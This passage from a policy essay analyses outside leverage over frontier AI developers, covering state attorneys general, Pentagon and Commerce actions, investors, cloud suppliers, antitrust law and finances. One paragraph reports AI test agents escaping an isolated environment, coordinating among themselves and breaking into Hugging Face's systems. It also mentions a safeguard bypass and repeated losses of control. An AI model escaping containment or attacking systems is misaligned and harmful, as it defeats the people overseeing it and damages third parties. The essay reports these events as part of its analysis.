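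Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's first plan would have turned the non-profit into a separate philanthropy with no stated link to AI safety. Under pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the non-profit in charge, but the two officials kept negotiating. In a letter to OpenAI's board, quoted by MLex, they wrote that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

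They let the restructuring go ahead in late October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main terms were these:

| Subject | Term | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The non-profit alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them | Non-profit board |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Nobody in particular; it is a duty on directors |
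| New models | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | A committee of the non-profit board |
| Ownership | A sale of the company, a change of mission and most new voting shares need the non-profit's consent | Non-profit board |
| Notice | OpenAI must warn of major changes in governance, in California at least 21 days ahead | Both attorneys general |
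| Information | Senior managers will meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company will report publicly every year | California's attorney general and the public |

In return, Bonta promised not to object. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer accepting governance terms to get something it needed, and it passes all four tests of leverage. OpenAI needed a decision by the end of the year because part of SoftBank's investment depended on it. No other official could give the same permission. Jennings and Bonta could wait, and they worked together, so OpenAI could not play one against the other.

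However, the two officials mostly preserved an existing power. The non-profit already controlled the business, and the memorandum describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice". Jennings and Bonta gained information, notice and a contract they can enforce, but no veto of their own over models. The non-profit's board can also give up its controlling shares. Bonta would get 21 days' notice and would need legal grounds to stop it.

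The non-profit's directors may not count as outsiders, since all but one also sat on the commercial company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory".

OpenAI's memorandum with Attorney General Bonta is harder to undo than the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which the two companies apparently made redundant after six months. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI can't offer Bonta a share of its revenue in return for ending the memorandum, although a future attorney general might be more willing to end it.

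Officials would struggle to repeat the bargain with other firms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all began as businesses, so they hold no charitable assets that an attorney general must protect. Bonta and Jennings had this leverage because OpenAI's founders happened to set it up as a charity.

### A year under the agreement

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes the delays but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why they happened, so they may predate the agreement. Even so, people with no duty to shareholders have slowed the release of a frontier model.

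They did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Roughly 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided they did not have to stop the tests. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

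Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The memorandum lets them oversee how OpenAI develops models, but it explicitly lets them halt only releases, and these models had not been released.

OpenAI has kept at least one promise, which was to appoint a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine directors still sit on the boards of both the non-profit and the company.

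Both attorneys general have since turned to legal compulsion. Delaware served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and Bonta had already issued one (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give his office the details (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

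If Bonta's account is right, quarterly meetings did not get him the information he needed. But he sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any developer, including those that were never charities. He has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. A judge who granted that order could end up supervising how a frontier developer tests its models, which would be closer to shared control than anything the memorandum gives the state.

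Fines alone would matter much less. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released a coding model in February. OpenAI denies the accusation. The penalties could run into millions of dollars, but OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5 million an hour.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

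In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to meet national defence needs. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

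Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to counter sabotage and spying. A designation keeps a company out of defence contracts and can stop other contractors from using its products in their military work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

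Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, but they objected to a supplier having the final say. This is evidence for part of premise 4, because a counterparty with leverage asked for power over how AI is used rather than for money. But it asked Anthropic to remove a limit, so if Anthropic had agreed, the military alone would have decided a question over which a private company had held a partial veto.

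The contract was a small loss, worth at most little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company was far more worried that contractors and other customers would leave. Its finance chief told the court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The designation may have cost it some sales, but it did not deter investors, who supplied large sums in May and November.

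Anthropic had not given way by the time it asked for the rehearing, and the four tests help to explain why. Military orders were not essential to it, and it had plenty of other buyers. Hegseth's threat was serious mainly because it extended to those other buyers too.

The Pentagon also had another supplier available. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept similar limits, though it accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and had to tighten the wording on surveillance within days. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed that contract. One developer's limit will therefore hold only if its rivals insist on it too.

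The appeals ruling may make such limits harder to defend. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning, a developer that gave an independent body a veto over military uses could be excluded too, because somebody outside the government could still interfere.

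### Switching off a model

Export controls on AI began with chips. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule extended them to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but left in place the 2018 law that allows such controls.

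It used that law against Anthropic in June 2026, in a case described by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*:

- **12 June:** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. This covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
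- **26 June:** A second letter let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos. Otherwise only approved American institutions could have it.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored international access to Fable with tighter guardrails.

Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. They published no criteria and stretched existing doctrine, which had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

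The Commerce Department's letter is the best evidence yet for premise 3, that outsiders can make a credible threat. Unlike a cloud provider, the department could act without breaching a contract or losing a customer. It only had to send the letter, and Anthropic and the businesses that used its models bore the loss.

The government got more than tighter guardrails. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of who may use their most advanced systems. An executive order that June also created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. If officials can use this process to hold a model back, they have a power that no investor, chipmaker or cloud company has publicly obtained.

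It is less clear that this power will last. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and by October Trump had laid out a safety framework under which, according to Duball, companies regulate themselves. The licensing power has a firmer basis because it rests on an act of Congress, so any later administration could send another letter.

Each use also gives foreigners a reason to look for alternatives. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though much of Europe was allied with the United States.

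Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and nobody can switch off a copy that a user has downloaded. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test involving 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20. A foreign government that lost access to an American model would therefore still lose capability, but it would lose less if the gap narrowed.

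### A request about cryptography

In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work left to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The two companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found.

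*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request concerned what developers may study, a question that arises before anyone decides who may use a finished model. It was apparently not an order, and the companies addressed some of the agency's concerns without accepting its control. The June letters may have made the companies more willing to listen, but there is no public evidence that they did.

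The NSA also has its own interests. It protects American secrets and collects other people's, so it could gain from knowing about a weakness that nobody else has found. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because others could make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). An agency that decided alone which findings to release would hold considerable power that nobody else could check.

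### One executive or several institutions

Much of this appears to move control from a company to a president rather than share it. In 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude, then stopped everybody else from using its best models. Neither decision needed a vote in Congress. In December 2025 Trump had also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Successful challenges would leave fewer institutions with a say. The executive accepted no limits in return, so this was not a pact.

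Supporters of shared control could reply that the executive need not hold this power alone, because legislatures, courts and other governments can share it. How well this works depends on whether one institution can act alone or needs the others to agree. Suppose two bodies review every new model and make their mistakes independently. Each would stop 60 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones.

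| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 60% | 10% |
| Either body can stop a release | 84% | 19% |
| Both must agree to stop a release | 36% | 1% |

Letting either body refuse a release stops more of the dangerous models and prevents a president from rushing one out alone. Requiring both to agree before acting against a company protects it from a vindictive official. A country could sensibly use both rules, letting either body veto a risky release but requiring both to approve penalties such as Anthropic's designation.

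The United States has some of the government powers that could be used to win shared control. Attorneys General Bonta of California and Jennings of Delaware each had to be satisfied before OpenAI could restructure. A coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating the company in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), all Republicans, wrote to Altman in August that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed "an imminent risk". Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, so the pressure comes from both parties. Members of a Senate subcommittee have also demanded answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*), though a letter from senators can't force the company to halt a model.

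These institutions are much slower than the executive. In 19 days, the Commerce Department's letters changed who could use two models and how. Jennings's review of OpenAI took more than a year. Anthropic sued over its designations in March and waited until August and September for the main rulings, which conflicted. A decision that comes six months later may compensate a developer or deter the next abuse, but frontier models can be out of date by then.

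The objection is therefore right about how federal power worked in 2026, but that doesn't mean state power has to work that way. Congress could write criteria for licensing models, require the Commerce Department to give reasons, and let a court review an order within days. The government already has the leverage over developers that these changes would need.

Sharing power between countries is harder because the main developers are in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate guarantees of access, which would limit Washington's ability to cut them off without warning. Some allies have something to offer in return. The Netherlands, for example, licenses the export of ASML's chipmaking machines. But guaranteed access would let the Dutch use a model without giving them a say in whether it is safe to build.

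### What governments need from developers

*Who Can Say No?* observes that governments in turn depend on the companies they regulate, for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. When Trump banned Anthropic's products, he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, presumably because they could not replace Claude immediately.

Governments increasingly need frontier models for cyber defence. Models now find software flaws faster than many organisations can fix them, so a government that withdraws a model from attackers may also take it from its own defenders. This may be why the Commerce Department exempted trusted partners after only two weeks. A state without its own developer is in a weaker position, because if it banned a foreign model it would lose the defensive tool, while the developer would lose one of many markets.

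States also want jobs. According to the memorandum that Bonta signed, OpenAI brings California more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit, and the first term of the memorandum is that the company's headquarters stay there. California might have demanded more if OpenAI had been unable to move elsewhere.

Government overseers can also depend on AI firms for expertise. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI offered tools and training to the bodies that oversee how governments use AI for national security. These bodies need the help, but they would be learning how to judge government AI from a company that sells it.

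Developers also try to influence the rules. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that covers topics from model safety to energy. The company has also asked for stricter rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it urged California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The industry's political money is divided. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

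This spending seems to have achieved little in the November 2026 elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concludes that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong federal legislation is now much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature.

Smaller elections may be easier to sway. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. Delaware has only about a million residents, and its attorney general decides how strictly to enforce the state's terms with OpenAI.

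## Whether those with leverage would ask for shared control

Premise 4 holds that counterparties in general would ask for shared control and not just for profit. Two government counterparties have asked for something other than money. California's attorney general wanted notice of major changes at OpenAI, and the Pentagon wanted the final say over military uses of Claude. Private suppliers have so far shown little interest in shared control.

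### What each counterparty has asked for

| Counterparty | What it mainly wants | What it has obtained | Whether that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | Returns | No limit on profits at OpenAI; one of seven Anthropic board seats | The profit rights probably will; the investors lost the seat when Anthropic listed |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Returns, and an AI industry at home | Shares in several developers | Until they sell |
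| Cloud providers | Sales and early access to models | Minimum payments; Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | For the length of each contract; Microsoft has already lost its exclusive rights |
| Chipmakers | Sales | Large orders; non-voting shares in Anthropic; ASML's advisory seat at Mistral | They must win new orders for each generation of chips |
| Towns and utility commissions | Low bills, quiet and local income | Community funds, noise limits, minimum payments for electricity | Up to 12 years for Ohio's minimum payments |
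| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | A charity that keeps to its mission | Non-profit control of OpenAI, notice and information | California's terms last until both sides agree to end them |
| Defense Department | Freedom to use models for any lawful purpose | OpenAI's acceptance of that phrase, but not Anthropic's | Depends on contracts and the courts |
| Commerce Department | Keeping dangerous abilities from foreigners | Control over who could use two Anthropic models | It eased its orders within weeks but keeps the legal power |

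Public bodies have done the most to seek power over how developers build, release or use AI. Private companies sometimes seek it too, usually to protect their income. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a study by the British think tank Common Wealth of how big technology companies control firms they don't own, gives two examples. Companies that sell through Amazon's cloud marketplace need Amazon's approval to change their prices, which takes one to three months. Before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced language models and turn an existing one into a product.

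If that account is right, Microsoft, an investor without a vote, got a frontier developer to put off more advanced work. Microsoft wanted something to sell sooner, but the case suggests that counterparties can influence what a developer builds when they care enough.

The table shows what counterparties obtained, which may be less than they asked for. A cloud provider that demanded a veto and failed to get it would have little reason to say so, and many of these contracts are partly secret. The public record is therefore weak evidence that nobody has asked for shared control.

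### Owning the developer and everything else

Most counterparties make more money when developers grow. A veto that delayed one of Anthropic's models could cost Amazon money both as a supplier and as a shareholder.

Large asset managers and pension funds are in a different position, because they own shares in nearly every big company. They lose money if AI damages the rest of the economy. Suppose that releasing a model without further checks would add *G* to a developer's value but has a probability *p* of costing all other companies *L*. An investor that owns a fraction *s* of every company, including the developer, can expect to gain

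$$s\,(G - pL)$$

If *G* is $50 billion, *L* is $10 trillion and *p* is 1 percent, a pension fund that owns 1 percent of everything can expect to lose $0.5 billion when the developer skips the checks. An investor that owns 1 percent of the developer and nothing else can expect to gain $0.5 billion, so only the fund has a financial reason to want the checks. But the fund also gains if the probability of disaster is below 0.5 percent, so a fund manager who thinks the danger is that remote has no financial reason to object.

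*Who Can Say No?* appeals to these funds directly. It wants them to put three questions to every developer they own:

- Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

The funds would publish which companies had answered, and vote their shares accordingly. The essay also proposes that developers name the people who hold each power and publish how long each model took to build and to check. Legislatures would attach the questions to military budgets, and hospitals and banks would ask them before buying AI services. In a later stage, funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make outside supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases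 above a set level of ability and AI agents working outside a closed test environment.

The pressure on pension funds would come from their legal duty to the people whose money they manage. A trustee who ignored a risk that others had publicly named could not later claim ignorance. This pressure is fairly gentle, since a trustee could record the risk, decide that the share price allows for it, and keep the shares.

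The funds' votes won't achieve much at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote everyone else. The essay compares investors to a parliament that refuses to grant money, but a fund can use that power only when a company needs more money. Anthropic has needed less since its listing, so funds that want answers would do better to start with OpenAI, which is still raising money.

Developers may also resist a veto less than their interest in profit suggests. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed. They said that no company could slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. A veto that applied to all of them would put each one at much less of a disadvantage than a veto on that company alone. A supplier that serves several developers could ask them all for the same veto, without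 singling out one customer.

### What the public could withhold

The public has the most to gain from shared control but supplies none of the scarce inputs directly. It doesn't make chips or lend money to Anthropic, and one person who cancels a subscription has almost no effect on the company.

However, developers do need the public's data. As Garrido-Merchán points out, they train their models on the writing and images of much of humanity. The public would have strong leverage if it could withhold this material, but developers already have copies. The public's remaining leverage comes from data it has not yet handed over, such as health records.

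Common Wealth proposes that companies should get public data only if they share their own data for public research. Google, for example, has used public data from a European forecasting centre to train a weather model. Governments could write this condition into contracts and refuse access to companies that did not comply. The condition would give the public more data, but probably not a say over new models, because a developer that found the terms too strict could do without most individual datasets.

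The think tank also wants governments to fund an international research institution that would build its own AI models. The institution would need computing power, public data and salaries high enough to attract people from the big companies. Unlike most proposals for shared control, this one does not require any AI firm to agree, and it would give the public a better alternative if bargaining with the firms failed.

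The obstacle is cost. Common Wealth notes that the £300 million Britain had committed to a public AI computing facility was about half what Google spent on a single data centre in 2022. Anthropic spent more than twenty times that £300 million on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A public institution with a far smaller budget could do useful research, but its models would not be good enough to replace the leading ones.

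The public's most valuable assets are its votes and pension savings, but elected officials control permits and export licences, and fund managers control the savings. As in South Africa, the people who gain a say may not be the ones who withhold anything. But they need representatives who also want shared control, and a governor trying to attract a data centre may not want it.

### Three suppliers and one veto

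A supplier that does want shared control has to worry about its competitors. Suppose three cloud companies serve one developer and together earn 30 a year from it. They agree to serve it only if an independent body can veto dangerous deployments. Each values that veto at 4, because a disaster would hurt its other business.

If all three insist, the developer accepts the veto and divides its business equally, so each supplier gets 10 plus 4. If any of them drops the demand, the developer refuses the veto and gives all its business to the suppliers that have dropped it. One supplier then faces these payoffs:

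| What the supplier does | Both others insist | One other insists | Neither insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the demand | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Drops it and pays a fine of 20 | 10 | −5 | −10 |

Without a fine, each of the three does better by dropping the demand, whatever the others do. They all drop it and get 10 each, though they could each have had 14. So they would not get the veto even if all three sincerely wanted it.

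If a law fined suppliers 20 for serving a developer without a veto, they would always do better to insist on one. Any fine above 16 would be enough, because a supplier can gain at most 16 by dropping the demand.

The suppliers could instead sign a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed. Until then, they continue to earn 10 each.

| What the supplier does | Both others sign | At least one refuses |
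|---|---|---|
| Signs | 14 | 10 |
| Refuses | 10 | 10 |

Signing is now safe, because no supplier can end up insisting alone. The contract still needs a penalty for leaving, or a supplier could sign, then leave and take the whole 30. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a similar rule for developers, under which the supervisor would gain the power to stop them only after a set number had signed, as with a treaty.

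Any one of the three cloud companies could block an agreement that all of them must sign. If two signatures were enough, the third company could stay out and take all the developer's business. A new cloud company could take the business even after all three had signed, so the contract would work only while few others could serve the developer.

A shortage of computing power would help suppliers keep a promise to demand shared control. If no supplier had capacity for more than 13, one that dropped the demand alone would earn 13 instead of 30. It would earn 14 by insisting, so it would keep its promise if it trusted both others to keep theirs. The best time to try this is therefore during a shortage, and the worst is during a glut.

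### Making cloud providers enforce the rules

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes the kind of legal duty that would change these payoffs. Governments would make cloud companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks must check customers' identities and help stop money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what they were doing and cut off any that broke the rules. The duty would also cover firms that run AI in their own data centres, so it would apply to Google even though Google has no outside cloud provider.

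Providers already collect much of the information they would need in order to send bills. They can estimate the most computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the time:

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

If 40,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 34 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. Cloud providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

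Cloud companies can't tell from this whether the model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues say that checking whether a developer had run a particular safety test would require access to its code and data, unless new privacy technology lets the developer prove it another way. So in the example of the three suppliers, the independent body would have to judge the model, and the cloud companies would carry out its decision.

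A developer could also split its work among several cloud providers so that none of them saw a large run. Anthropic already uses several for ordinary business reasons, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

The proposal could work even if Amazon and Microsoft did not want shared control, which makes it stronger than an appeal to their interests, but it depends on legislation. Biden's order gave the government a way to make providers restrict foreign customers involved in malicious cyber activity, but no explicit power to stop a customer from training a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or developers could move their work to places that had not.

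### The competition-law problem

The contract among three suppliers might be illegal under the Sherman Act. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including most agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to AI developers that agree to stop work on dangerous models.

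A developer that pauses by itself takes little legal risk. Companies that formally agree to pause take much more, because they promise one another to supply less. The risk is lower if each company signs separately with the same auditor, which tests the models and decides when to pause. But a court might still see this as coordination, since one company's failed test would stop its competitors' work. Notification, verification and penalties make an agreement more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that it exists.

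Suppliers face a related antitrust risk. ProMarket warns that a court could treat Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share technical data and have access to an advanced AI model, as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. If three cloud companies refused to serve a developer until it accepted a veto, their conduct would fit that description at least as well.

They could argue that the veto makes everyone safer, but Felstead doubts this would work. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for buyers. AI might be different, since its worst risks fall on people who aren't buyers. A company's lawyer would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

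On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law, and the complaint uses this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Suppliers that discussed a joint veto in public could expect to be sued too, with their statements used as evidence.

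AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable because an agreement that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead.

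Narrower solutions have a better chance. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, contains an exemption for companies that work together on AI security. The threats it defines include stolen model weights and hidden backdoors, so it would not obviously protect a joint demand for a veto. A Lawfare article proposes that regulators promise to weigh the benefits of genuine safety research instead of condemning it automatically. In late 2024, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which Just Security says made the uncertainty worse, but they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

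A law requiring the veto would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The threat of a fine would also make each supplier insist on the veto. A private contract could create the same incentive, but it would leave the suppliers exposed to lawsuits.

### Who would hold the veto

Sharing control with commercial partners could leave fewer companies in control of AI. Common Wealth calculates that Google, Microsoft and Amazon provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. If these three companies also won vetoes over Anthropic and OpenAI, they could delay models that compete with their own and claim to be acting out of caution.

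Common Wealth probably overstated how lasting such influence is. In 2024 it described OpenAI as a satellite of Microsoft, but by April 2026 OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. The danger would be greater if a veto were harder to bargain away than Microsoft's exclusive rights.

Suppliers could avoid the problem by demanding a veto for someone else. *Who Can Say No?* describes an independent body with five to seven members and no seat for any developer or fund under review. No contributor could provide more than 20 percent of its money, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. The body would begin by judging companies' answers to the three questions, but it could later help oversee a supervisor with power to stop a model. Similar rules could keep cloud companies from controlling a body they had insisted on. But such rules would also give those companies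 less reason to insist, since they would be risking sales for a power they could not use.

Belfield accepts more concentration in return for public control. He proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier models together. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train a model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it. Private developers could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own.

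Governments could enforce shared control by regulating chip sales, without banning anyone from training a model. America's allies would have some leverage because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. They could threaten to build a rival project, but the threat is hard to believe because several of them depend on American military protection.

Belfield rates the partnership above private and purely national projects for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility. He admits that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Washington would probably make the final decisions, while allies and companies would have a right to be heard and could leave. They could not stop a model they objected to, so the arrangement falls short of shared control.

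Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, also discusses requiring several parties' consent before a large training run. If the allies held some of the cryptographic keys needed to start the chips, each would have a veto. The United States would have to agree to give them the keys, and it would have little reason to unless it could not get the chips any other way.

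## Whether leverage fades once AI earns its own revenue

A veto won from a developer that badly needs chips or money is worth little if the developer can take it back once the need passes. Premise 5 is that what outsiders win would last. We can test it by asking how close developers are to covering their costs from revenue, and whether doing so would end their dependence on investors, chipmakers, cloud providers and states.

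### How much outside money the two developers need

A firm's external financing need is the part of its spending that its own operating cash flow and savings cannot cover:

$$F = \max(0,\; X - C - S)$$

Here *X* is spending, *S* is savings and *C* is operating cash flow, which is what remains after a firm has paid its running costs, including cloud bills. *X* should therefore include only other spending, such as buildings, equipment and loan repayments. A firm that has 50 in savings and wants to spend 40 on data centres needs no outside money if its operations bring in 10, but needs 20 if they lose 30.

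Anthropic's filings support the view that it needs little outside money. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to the amended prospectus as Rijo reports it, for a nine-month total of $33.24 billion. Its operating loss over those nine months was only about $1.3 billion. The net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger liability, though no cash left the company.

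Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in those months, so it needed no outside financing, even without drawing on its savings.

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from press reports and are harder to check. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, based on documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*. The two figures are probably compatible, because adjusted results usually leave out costs such as paying employees in stock.

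| Third quarter of 2026 ($ billions) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating result | −0.6 | −13.5 |
| Adjusted operating result | About +2.5 | −10.9 |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference does not much affect the companies' losses, which are what someone has to finance.

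If OpenAI's adjusted loss roughly matches the cash it uses, the $11 billion it had secured by early December would last about three months, and the full $20 billion it wants would last less than six. It also has money from earlier rounds, but investors have complained that they can't see enough of its finances. OpenAI clearly still needs investors, though Anthropic doesn't for now.

### Anthropic's bills to 2045

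A company with positive cash flow today may still have promised more than it can pay later. EconoTimes, citing the filing of 10 November, reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The table spreads the money evenly within each period and compares it with $67.8 billion, which is what Anthropic would earn in a year if every quarter matched the third.

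| Period | Due ($ billions) | Average per year ($ billions) | Share of current yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 104% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117.2 | 173% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30.0 | 44% |

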